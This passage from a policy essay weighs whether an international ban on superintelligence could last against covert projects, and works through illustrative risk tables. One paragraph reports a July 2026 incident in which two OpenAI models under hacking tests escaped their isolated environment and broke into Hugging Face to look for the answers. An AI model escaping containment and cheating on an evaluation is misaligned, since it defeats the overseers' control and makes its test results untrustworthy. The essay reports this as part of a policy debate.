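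The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This criticism applies fully to the values of p above. We can use the arithmetic to see which assumptions matter, but not to determine which row of the table matches reality.

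### How long could a ban last?

MIRI thinks that a country outside the agreement with little computing power would need many years of research to overcome the coalition's advantage in chips. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, it would be "virtually impossible" for anyone else to make the most advanced AI chips, and the chips outsiders already had would gradually wear out. This is a good argument about poor countries, but a weaker one about a large country that leaves the agreement after several years with its data centres intact. The draft agreement would require such a country to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its AI hardware, but it might refuse.

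The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander reports its calculation that a government using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to build an AI that could rapidly improve itself and give that government a decisive advantage. Legal projects would keep advancing under the AI Futures Project's plan, and Rodriguez and Cox summarise the argument that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with them. A complete ban would remove those legal projects, so a hidden programme would have fewer new ideas to copy. But if it succeeded in year 12, nobody else would have an AI of similar strength to oppose it.

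Carlsmith expects a ban to hold for a few years but doubts it could last for decades. He thinks the early years would be the most valuable for safety research anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the world has avoided a large nuclear war for 80 years, and say that another 80 years without superintelligence might well be enough.

Politics could end a ban before any breakthrough did. Alexander notes that the main treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons held for a few decades, but Russia's war in Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023, and the last treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI ban had a 5% chance of collapsing politically each year, it would have a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years. One hundred independent small groups would pose about the same risk if each had a 0.05% chance per year of defeating the ban.

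### Is it futile to try?

In Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, security expert Bruce Schneier calls all attempts to control AI futile, including export controls, kill switches and pauses in research. He was responding to an incident in July 2026, when two OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. He says most controls apply in only one country, and most don't affect models that people run on their own machines. He also says that smaller open models with good software around them can match the leading ones, and that any advantage the American companies have lasts only a few months. He would rather give defenders the best AI available.

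Schneier's point about local models is correct, but he is mainly discussing hacking skills that many models already have, while a ban is meant to prevent something that nobody has built. A worldwide ban would also apply in every country. Schneier agrees that regulation would have to be global and says this "feels like an impossible prospect". His essay is therefore a strong argument that governments won't agree on a ban, but it doesn't show that a ban would fail if they did.

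Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation, meaning any policy that tries to limit how many actors have powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread, that the cost of training even a leading model is insignificant to a state, and that criminals can ignore licences. As training gets cheaper, they expect that inspecting data centres will work less well and governments will need increasingly harsh measures to get the same result.

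A ban that controlled chips would partly address the point about cost, because even a rich government can't buy chips that nobody will sell it. It would not do the same for the point about cheaper training, which most supporters of a ban accept.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation makes the world more fragile. If a few companies supply all the AI, everyone who uses the same model shares its weaknesses, as Windows users did when computer worms spread in the 2000s. If the weights then leak, a society that relied on keeping them secret has few other defences. They prefer resilience, or preparing to limit the damage. They suggest early warning systems, mandatory reports of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against hackers and pandemics. Most of these would be useful with or without a ban.

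The two approaches conflict over open models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour releasing them, so that power doesn't become concentrated and defenders have good tools, but they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They consider a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals a speculative risk. Resilience makes sense if society can survive its mistakes, and Narayanan and Kapoor would treat a small actor's success as a shock that society could absorb. People who think the first superintelligence could kill everyone don't expect society to get a second chance if a small actor builds one.

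### Would the world be safer without a ban?

A ban that might fail could still be better than no ban. Without a ban, small actors would still exist, and they would have more new papers to read and stronger models to download. Large companies would also probably build superintelligence before small actors did.

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10%. Suppose, for illustration, that this is the risk without a ban, and that a ban that holds for ten years lets researchers cut it to 5%. Suppose also that a secret group that breaks the ban is careless, so the risk if it succeeds is 30%.

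| Chance that a small actor breaks the ban | Overall risk with the ban | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 63% | 21% | 10% |

On these numbers, the ban makes the world safer as long as the chance of a small actor's success is below 20%. But the result depends heavily on the 30%. If a secret group would be no more dangerous than a company, the ban is better at every failure rate. The ban also looks better to people who are very worried about AI. Someone who puts the risk without a ban at 95%, and thinks a ban that held would halve it, would still prefer a ban with a 63% chance of failing, since it would reduce the risk to 77%.

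Waiting has other drawbacks. Carlsmith allows for a 0.1% chance each year of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, which a safe superintelligence might have prevented. About 0.75% of people die each year, and some of them might have lived much longer with its help. He concludes that each extra year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today. He thinks the first few years would easily meet that standard, but is less sure about later decades.

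Small actors would raise this standard over time. If their chance of success grew 1.5-fold a year, as in the earlier table, the 100 groups would have a combined chance of 0.1% in the first year and nearly 4% in the tenth. Breaking the ban raises the risk from 5% to 30% in this example, so by the tenth year safety research would have to reduce the risk by about one extra percentage point a year to offset the threat from small actors.
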